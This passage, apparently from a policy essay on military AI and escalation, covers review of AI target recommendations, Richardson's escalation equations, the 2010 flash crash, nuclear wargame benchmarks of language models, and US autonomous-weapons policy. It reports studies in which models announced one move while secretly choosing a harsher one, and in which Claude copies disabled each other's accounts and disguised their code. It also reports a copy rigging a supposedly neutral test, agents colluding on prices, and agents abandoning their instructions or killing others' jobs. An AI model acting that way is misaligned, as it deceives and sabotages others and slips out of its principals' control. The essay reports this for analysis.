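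In this case the AI extended human attention by finding something people had overlooked. But it could not identify who was in the vehicle, and it gave the commander one more decision to make during a raid.

### Whether AI can do the checking

The most promising response to the backlog is to use AI to help review decisions too. Working quickly and without tiring, a checking system could read every file on every target, compare ten years of satellite images and pass only the doubtful cases to people. Reviewers could then spend their limited time on those cases.

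A checker could save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, and the checker flags 90% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. People then have to review 116 targets instead of 1,000. At half an hour each, that takes 58 hours of work rather than 500, so three people at a time could do the work instead of 21. If they judge every flagged target correctly, only two wrong targets get through.

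This result depends on the checker making different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors come from an outdated database that the checker also trusts. It will miss all 15, and also about half an error from the other five, so that 15 or 16 wrong targets get through instead of two. In general, if a share *c* of the errors come from a source the checker shares, and it misses a share *m* of the rest, then the share that gets through is

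*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*

If *c* is 75%, even a checker that catches every other kind of error leaves three quarters of the mistakes in place. Improving the checker's general accuracy would help very little, but giving it a different source of information could remove most of the errors. A second copy of the same model is a poor checker for the same reason, especially if it reads the same file.

A person and a machine will often make different mistakes, but not if both rely on the same wrong database entry. At Minab, according to Semafor, human reviewers had the same outdated information as the system whose output they were approving.

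Older figures show how much it can matter whether analysts and machines make the same mistakes. According to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Current systems are presumably better. At those overall rates, the analyst and the machine would both be wrong in about 6% of cases if their mistakes were unrelated. If the machine failed whenever the analyst did, both would be wrong in 16% of cases, and consulting the machine would not correct any of the analyst's mistakes. The actual share was probably between the two, because bad weather and camouflage make objects harder for both to identify.

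After the strike on Minab, Central Command worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven system, including added AI checks, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

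The open-source material may be the most valuable of these changes, because its errors can differ from those in the military's own records. A fair amount of public information showed a school at the Minab site, including a 2018 commercial image of brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. A checker with access to that image could have questioned the target even though the official database was wrong and might have contained no internal contradictions.

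Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases by itself. If it flags a school, someone has to amend the record, or the same building could appear on the next list. This restriction is sensible because a system that could rewrite official intelligence could also spread its own mistakes, and an enemy who deceived it could do lasting damage. But correcting the record, the slowest part of the process, is still as slow as before. The analyst's note from 2019 had not reached the main database after seven years.

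People also have to act on the warnings. If CNN's sources are right, officials already had alerts about old intelligence and bypassed them. Busy staff will be tempted to do the same with a checker that raises 98 false alarms for every 18 real ones, as in the example above. Commanders can reduce that temptation by requiring someone to clear each flagged target before it is struck, but this slows the campaign and gives people under pressure to strike quickly a reason to switch the flags off.

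A good checker can also create a new form of automation bias. Even before Maven had a check for stale intelligence, some staff reportedly expected it to catch the problem. Now that it has one, reviewers have a better reason to assume that an unflagged target is sound, and they may examine it less carefully.

Commanders can measure how often reviewers miss targeting errors. Airport security services project images of fictional weapons onto X-ray screens to measure how often their staff notice them. A targeting staff could likewise add known errors to its target lists during exercises, such as a school still labeled as a military building, and count how many the software and the reviewers each catch. The number that both miss would be the most informative.

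## Do opposed AI systems escalate on their own?

Mistakes that human operators miss do less harm if the fighting tends to die down by itself than if opposed systems keep provoking each other. Which happens depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other.

### A simple model of escalation

In the 1930s Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and Quaker, described arms races with a pair of equations. If *x* is Alice's hostility and *y* is Bob's, then:

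rate of change of *x* = *k* × *y* − *a* × *x*

rate of change of *y* = *l* × *x* − *b* × *y*

The reaction rates, *k* and *l*, measure how strongly each side responds to the other's hostility. The decay rates, *a* and *b*, measure how quickly each side's hostility fades without provocation.

After a shock, hostility dies away if *a* × *b* is greater than *k* × *l*, and grows exponentially if it is less. To see why, suppose Bob's hostility stays at 1. Alice's settles at *k* ÷ *a*, where her reaction to Bob balances the decay of her own hostility. That level would hold Bob's hostility at (*k* × *l*) ÷ (*a* × *b*). If this is less than 1, he ends up calmer than he began, and each further round lowers the tension. Richardson also added a constant to each equation for standing grievances, which makes a stable pair settle at a steady level of tension instead of at zero.

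Suppose that without AI, Alice and Bob each react at a rate of 1 per hour and calm down at a rate of 2 per hour. The product of their calming rates (4) is greater than the product of their reaction rates (1), so hostility dies away, halving about every 42 minutes. Speed alone does not cause escalation in this model. If AI delegates made both processes 30 times faster, hostility would still die away, 30 times sooner.

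Delegates could make conflict more dangerous by speeding up reactions without speeding up de-escalation. A drone can return fire within a second, but people may still need an hour to find out that the first shot was a mistake and convince the other side. If the reaction rates triple to 3 while the decay rates stay at 2, hostility doubles every 42 minutes instead of halving.

Restraint on one side could prevent this. If only Alice's reaction rate triples, the product of the two rates is 3, still less than 4, and the pair settles down. But the equations leave out what Bob might lose by staying calm. They also assume smooth reactions, whereas a real system might ignore ten small provocations and respond to the eleventh with full force. Two systems like that could settle down in every exercise and still escalate without limit in a crisis.

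### How much a delay costs

Once hostilities are growing, the harm from a late correction depends on how many times they double before it arrives. They grow by a factor of 2^(correction delay ÷ doubling time), which the table gives for several cases.

| Hostilities double every | 2-minute delay | 10-minute delay | 30-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| 10 minutes | 1.15 | 2 | 8 |
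| 2 minutes | 2 | 32 | 32,768 |

If Alice needs ten minutes to understand and stop what her drones are doing, a conflict that doubles every hour grows by only 12% in that time, while one that doubles every two minutes grows 32-fold. The growth depends only on the ratio of her response time to the doubling time, so halving the conflict's speed would protect her as much as halving her response time.

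Physical weapons could not produce the largest figure in the table, because the supply would run out first. If one of Alice's hundred drones is fighting at the start and the number doubles every two minutes, all of them are fighting after a little over 13 minutes, and the growth stops. Flight times also slow escalation. If each side waits for an attack to land before it replies, a five-minute flight means at least five minutes between strikes.

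That second brake fails if the systems respond to launches instead of hits. Neither brake does much to slow cyber conflict, where attacks can arrive almost at once and copying a program costs almost nothing. A limit on growth also doesn't prevent disaster if it is too high. The largest nuclear arsenals are finite, but they hold far more weapons than either side could survive.

### The market crash of May 6, 2010

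The best-documented case of automated systems aggravating one another comes from finance. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report, which describes the central events as follows:

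1. Investors were already nervous about European debt. By 2:30 p.m., the value of standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55% since early morning.
2. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
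3. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly, probably bought the first of these contracts. They soon began reselling them, which added to the trading volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster.
4. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the fast traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. They traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by 1.7% in about 15 seconds.
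5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise.

The selling program in effect treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more, when much of the volume came from traders reselling what they had just bought. It finished selling in 20 minutes, whereas the same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using both human traders and programs that took account of price and time.

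During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The market then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*). CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with letting traders place the orders that led to the recovery. The selling program kept running until about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly, so the market recovered without anyone removing the original seller.

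This did not require a malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the fast traders' behaviour second by second with the three previous days and found that the relationship between price changes and the traders' purchases and sales was the same during the crash. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues had concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. The same trading had caused no such trouble on the previous days, but it helped to deepen the collapse when an unusually large and careless seller entered the market.

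The safeguard that worked was also automatic, since five seconds is too short for a person to understand a crash. People played a larger part in the market for individual shares, where many firms' trading systems had paused automatically. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real and whether a disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few of the shares they normally handled.

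With so many buyers gone, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. A short pause for everyone had helped the E-Mini market, but many separate pauses worsened the trouble in individual shares. The full explanation came much later, in joint findings released on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

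The comparison with war has limits. Battlefields lack circuit breakers because no central authority controls both sides, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* points out. Falling prices also eventually attract buyers, which calms markets, whereas a sunk ferry does not calm a conflict. And the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the day's most extreme trades after the market closed, but deaths cannot be reversed. The crash shows that ordinary automated systems can drive each other to extremes within minutes, but not how often weapons would do so.

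### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have looked for escalation more directly by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises an early experiment, from 2024, in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary nations. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions were more common than escalation and nuclear attacks were rare.

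In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were more aggressive than the experts.

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, then ran a longer test with the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two nuclear-armed powers. One had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks.

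On every turn both sides moved at once. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then announced an action and secretly chose the one it would actually take. The options formed a 30-step ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models were shown only descriptions of the steps, but Payne gave each step a score for analysis, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out war. The game also included occasional accidents, which replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and were revealed only to the affected model.

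In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options ranging from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing. Models de-escalated only by reducing the violence, and the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

Nuclear threats appeared in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Payne could observe the opponent's response to 268 nuclear threats and strikes, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them, which in Richardson's terms means strong reactions and weak decay.

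All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident turned a smaller nuclear step into the largest one. In one of these games, it had shown restraint for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical strikes, "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". Some operators might have approved those strikes, but the accident turned them into an all-out attack that nobody had chosen.

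Deadlines changed behaviour sharply. In the nine games with no stated deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player. Its highest step in each game had a median score of 175, which is nuclear posturing without any use of weapons. In the twelve games with a deadline, that median rose to 900, above the level of threatening all-out nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline but six of its eight with one. Claude's wins fell from six in six games to two in six, partly because it had learned to predict restraint from GPT-5.2.

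Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, the result is a warning against testing models only in open-ended games. An operator who had seen only those games would have thought GPT-5.2 almost too passive, and real crises often have deadlines.

The open-ended games also suggest why one-sided restraint is hard to keep up. Opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back and escalated because it was safe, whereas in Richardson's model a calm player can stabilise the pair. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game lasted all 40 turns. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. These are single games, but they fit the idea that restraint works better when both sides share it.

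Honesty, like restraint, was unreliable. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle and high levels it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of cases. An opponent that relied on its early record would often have underestimated how far it would go later.

### A larger test of single decisions

Payne's experiment used a few complex games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models on a very large number of single decisions. The team, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave every version to each model five times and collected 380,560 responses.

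The eight models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In the escalation scenarios, they could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. They chose a nuclear option in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of responses, and almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did.

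The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

Inconsistency matters more over a long crisis than in a single decision. Suppose Alice's delegate has an independent 10% chance of recommending a nuclear threat at each decision. After 20 decisions, there is an 88% chance that it has done so at least once. Her staff would learn little from one cautious test answer about what it would do over a week.

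Jensen and colleagues tested how models answer a question, not how two models respond to each other, so their results provide little evidence about Richardson's reaction rates. But GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. A 2% chance of nuclear use per turn would give about a 28% chance of nuclear use at some point in a 16-turn game, roughly the average length of Payne's games. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games.

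Repeated chances are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. The back-and-forth between opponents may have led GPT-5.2 to escalate further, or the game's rules and story may have. Running the benchmark's scenarios over many turns, with a second model as the opponent, would help separate these explanations.

### Objections to the simulations

Payne's game rewarded winning, and every game ended with a winner, so a concession mainly brought defeat closer. A real government, by contrast, may accept a small loss to avoid a war. The briefings also encouraged aggression. They described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and some included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. The models cited the closing opportunity in every game with that warning, but they may only have been repeating the briefing.

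This is a serious objection to any claim that AI systems are aggressive by nature, but it is weaker against the worry about delegates, because principals fighting a war will usually tell their delegates to win it. The rules also cannot explain why three models behaved so differently under them. If Alice wants her delegate to consider a concession, she probably has to tell it so and then test whether it ever makes one.

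Another objection is that the models were playing a part. Their training data includes novels, films and histories full of leaders who refuse to back down, and a model that recognises a crisis as fictional may produce the drama typical of the genre. A study without fictional leaders would help answer this objection, and Anthropic has run one, described below.

Prompts also affect the models' answers. Jensen and colleagues found that, in otherwise identical scenarios, models chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate by up to 8 percentage points, though the increase was statistically significant for only three of the eight models.

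So no single percentage describes how escalatory a model is. Better instructions might make an operator's AI system less likely to escalate. But in a real crisis, much of what the system reads will be alarming, and the operator's rival may have written some of it.

The last objection is that no country lets a language model make a head of state's decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons. A language model is more likely to summarise intelligence or draft a list of options. Its tendencies still matter there because of automation bias, which is people's habit of relying too much on automated advice. If the model often suggests a nuclear threat as an option, a tired adviser may come to see that as a normal choice.

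The objection is stronger when these studies are used to predict a flash war, which would more likely start among automated defences than between presidents. A drone's control software may follow a handful of fixed rules that don't take national prestige into account. Its designers largely choose how strongly it reacts, and a language model's answers are little evidence of what they chose. The experiments are better evidence about AI advisers and planners than about weapons.

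### Clashing instructions without a war

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with newer models and no fictional leaders. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a program on a shared computer, one in the programming language Rust, for instance, and another in TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

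The copies consistently fought. Each quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Nobody had told them to compete or promised a reward for winning. They had incompatible instructions, misread each other's motives and were able to interfere with each other, much like the two delegates in Marwala's account of how an unwanted war could start.

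How the fights ended depended greatly on the model. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one copy locked out the others or the conflict never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The copies worked out that their orders conflicted, cleaned up their malicious code and agreed to stop. In many of these runs, they also apologised and asked for a human to step in.

This is the best evidence that escalation is not inevitable, and that later models can be much better at ending it. But the truce often came late. Most runs with the newer models took up to two hours to settle. Models in the Mythos class were quick to use force, and some locked out their rivals before making peace. In a war, the harm done before the truce might be irreversible. All three agents were also copies of one model, which may have helped them understand each other more easily than delegates built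 by rival states would.

Operators could also lose some control if their AI systems make peace. In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies held a contest to see whose version of the program performed best. The copy working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. If Bob's delegate gave up the island's harbour in the same way, Bob might be glad that the fighting had stopped, but he would have lost the harbour in a settlement he never saw.

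Other experiments by Anthropic show that competing agents can easily start to cooperate. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny. This cooperation benefits sellers at their customers' expense. But when agents shared a computer system with limited capacity and could not coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million jobs, of which the system accepted 117.

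Paliskara and colleagues, whose experiment with a shared computing budget was described earlier, tested the same question in three other settings: a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes. Across 77 scenarios and up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, using a separate agent for each user worked worse in every setting than using one agent for everybody. Most of the failures involved delay and inaction, so they are evidence of poor coordination more than of escalation.

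Some agents in the computing experiment also acted aggressively, shutting down other users' jobs without consent. The group usually got better results in trials where this happened than in other trials of the same scenario. Developers who train agents only on results might therefore encourage this behavior.

More communication did not reliably help. In the clinic, agents running on Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of cases when they could not message each other and in about 70% when they could. Clearer instructions worked much better. When the researchers told every agent not to put off an urgent patient, to act on information from any caller and to book before ending the call, the success rate rose to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent.

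A conflict could also grow because of poor coordination on one side. Alice's delegate may be a team of agents that share her goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that such teams can act less safely than a single agent. In one task, a manager agent and eight programmer agents built a tool to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no tool could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

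The researchers traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as another agent's responsibility. On the island, each of Alice's agents might handle its own drones correctly while none detected that the patrols together looked like an invasion. The experiment involved no opponent, so applying it to the island is an inference, but it suggests that testing a single agent can give Alice false confidence in a team.

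Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help the teams. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent the authority to fix problems anywhere in it. Alice could organise her own delegates that way, but she and Bob have no common manager who could do the same for both.

Rival delegates might manage with a shared rule instead. In the software queue tested by Paliskara and colleagues, separate Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value when they had to work out whose changes should go first. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, they achieved about 97%, even without a leader. However, there were few trials, and the agents had no reason to dispute the order, whereas Alice and Bob would first have to agree on one.

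## Does rivalry force each side to give up human control?

Alice may believe that her drones would make fewer terrible mistakes if she approved each attack, but still let them act alone because she expects Bob to give his drones the same freedom. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates when that expectation is enough to make her give up control.

### The delegation game

Alice and Bob each decide whether to keep people in charge of their weapons or to delegate. If only one side delegates, it gains *s* and its slower rival loses *s*. If both delegate, the gains cancel out. Delegation also causes accidents, such as a battle nobody ordered, so each side that delegates adds *c* to both sides' expected losses. The table gives the results in general and for *s* = 3 and *c* = 2.

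| | Bob keeps people in charge | Bob delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps people in charge | Both get 0 | Alice gets −*s* − *c* (−5), Bob gets *s* − *c* (1) |
| Alice delegates | Alice gets *s* − *c* (1), Bob gets −*s* − *c* (−5) | Both get −2*c* (−4) |

If Bob keeps people in charge, delegating takes Alice from 0 to *s* − *c*. If Bob delegates, delegating too takes her from −*s* − *c* to −2*c*, which is also a change of *s* − *c*. So if *s* is greater than *c*, Alice does better by delegating, whatever Bob does. Bob reasons the same way, so they both delegate and each ends up with −4, when they could each have had 0 by keeping people in charge.

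One side's gain from being faster is the other side's loss, while each decision to delegate makes each side lose *c*, or 2*c* in total. Alice delegates because she counts only her own loss of *c*.

A limit can therefore work by reducing what each side gains from delegating. If a rule cut *s* from 3 to 1.5, Alice would lose 0.5 by delegating, whatever Bob did. A limit can also make each side bear more of the harm from accidents. If Alice had to compensate Bob for the accidents she caused, she would lose 4 to gain 3 by delegating. In both cases she would keep people in charge without having to trust Bob, whereas a bare promise would change neither her gain nor her share of the harm.

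A promise can still hold if the two expect to meet again. Suppose each keeps people in charge until the other delegates, and then delegates for good. If *d* is the chance that each round leads to another, breaking the promise gains Alice *s* − *c* now and costs her 2*c* in every later round. Keeping it pays if

*d* ≥ (*s* − *c*) ÷ (*s* + *c*)

In the example, a 20% chance of another round is enough for Alice to keep her promise. If the prize rises to 38, she needs a 90% chance. Promises are therefore weakest where a single fast victory could decide the conflict.

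This also requires Alice to notice when Bob breaks his promise, which may be hard. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can already run autonomously, and only policy restricts them to semi-autonomous use. Such a weapon looks the same from the outside in either mode.

The game assumes that accidents hurt both sides equally. If most of the harm falls on Bob's civilians, Alice has even less reason to hold back. The game also treats *s* as known, but in practice Alice acts on her belief about the prize.

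### Threats that nobody can take back

Alice might also delegate because a machine will carry out a threat she would not. Suppose she warns Bob that she will sink any boat that enters her harbour. The harbour is worth 10 to him, and a war would leave him 40 worse off. He should send a boat if he thinks the chance that she will fire is below 20%. He knows she doesn't want a war either, so he probably sends it. But if she hands the decision to a system that fires automatically, and convinces him she can't call it off, he won't send the boat.

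The economist Thomas Schelling developed this logic in his 1960s work on bargaining and nuclear strategy. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. An agent with instructions that nobody can change gives a negotiator a similar advantage.

Economists later applied the idea to business and called it strategic delegation. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in 1987 that a firm's owners can gain by rewarding their manager for sales as well as profit, because rivals who expect him to sell aggressively may cut their own output. When both firms do this, both earn less than if neither had, whereas Alice and Bob crash if they both throw away their steering wheels.

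In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more persuasive. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Vladimir Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack.

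Among 800 members of the British public, those who read the automated version of the threat put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the ordinary version. In the first group, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11% in the second. Those who read the automated version also saw a greater risk that Russia would launch by mistake, which could itself be a reason to back down.

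A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out the explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but Schwartz and Horowitz could no longer show that it made them more willing to give way.

Schwartz and Horowitz then surveyed 117 British members of parliament, who read both versions. The MPs were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat, yet they put the chance of a launch at about 39% for both threats. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or may have thought that backing down from it would be easier to justify to voters. The results are uneven, but each survey found some advantage for the side making the automated threat.

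The scenario made that advantage easier to obtain by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, Alice would have to prove to Bob that she had given up control, and he would suspect her of keeping a hidden override. If he didn't believe her, she would have accepted the risk of an accidental war and gained nothing.

Leaders may also dislike giving up so much power. The Soviet Union came closest to doing so with Dead Hand, a system that monitored radiation, seismic activity and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker, so a person still made the last decision. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, that the United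 States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack on Washington. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues instead that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political decisions.

Limits on speed would do little to reduce this temptation, because a slow machine that nobody can overrule can make a threat just as believable as a fast one can.

### Drones without pilots in Ukraine

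The war in Ukraine is the clearest evidence that rivalry pushes people out of decisions to attack. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone flying towards a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, an investigation for The New York Times, that no human was piloting the drone.

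Operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station and then choose its exact target by itself, most likely a propane tank. An analyst at CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians.

The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officers and investigators, who belong to one side of the war, but much of it is physical. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, the drone was one of about six that flew together without transmitting radio signals. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone contained an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Investigators say its unencrypted memory held terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. Reporters photographed the same kind of computer in two other drones, and Nvidia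 confirmed the model.

The operators made their only decision before launch. The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have called it back if someone had walked up to the tanks.

Russia and Ukraine are both testing such weapons, as the delegation game predicts. Ukraine says Russia has tried them in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said his country was testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Kempkey and colleagues argue that proving a weapon in combat adds to an arms race, because it turns a prototype into a demonstrated weapon and gives every rival less time to plan.

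But the need for faster decisions can't explain the attack on the gas station, because a propane tank doesn't move. Autonomy also reduced the risk to drone pilots, who have become prime targets, and removed the need for a radio link that an enemy could jam. In the game, *s* therefore has to include survival and low cost as well as speed. A limit that only slowed decisions would leave those other advantages in place.

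The harm from accidents was also lopsided. The drone missed the gas station and killed three people, all on the Ukrainian side, while Russia lost only a cheap drone.

### Pressure on American policy

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that US policy permits lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

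This requirement demands less than it may seem to. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a human must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The requirement does not put a human in the loop. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The two statements are consistent only if "the loop" ends when somebody launches the weapon.

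Under the directive, the military does give up some effectiveness to keep control. A weapon that can't complete an attack within its set limits must break it off or request further input from its operator, so targets will sometimes escape. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. But the deputy secretary can waive most of that review in cases of "urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. Such a waiver loosens the rule when rivalry is most intense. In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

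On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to rewrite its autonomous weapons directive and barred companies from disabling AI models that the military had already deployed (Constantin, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, 2026). The Pentagon had 90 days for the rewrite (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hasty revision could endanger American troops and allies if it cut testing or left operators less room for judgement.

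On June 10, a U.S. Senate committee approved draft rules that would require ways for operators to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and a record of failures and near misses. The same draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang (2026) also reports, in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, that the office which would test these weapons against adaptive enemies faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds. Without good tests, leaders can't estimate *c* and may be tempted to treat it as zero.

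Hegseth then announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, "while winning the cost exchange". As in Ukraine, these systems are attractive at least as much for their numbers and price as for faster decisions.

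### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts allowed many military uses of Claude but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave the company until February 27 to agree, and it refused on February 26. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. These events are from the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

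Anthropic sued, and the courts have so far split. A district judge ruled for the company in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

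The dispute shows that a limit can be costly for a supplier that insists on it alone. It is weaker evidence that competition with foreign rivals forces militaries to remove people from decisions. The two sides were arguing over who may set the limits, and a contract that permits any lawful use doesn't itself require officers to stop approving targets. But it does remove a restraint that the military could not have lifted on its own in a crisis.

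### Automated cyber operations

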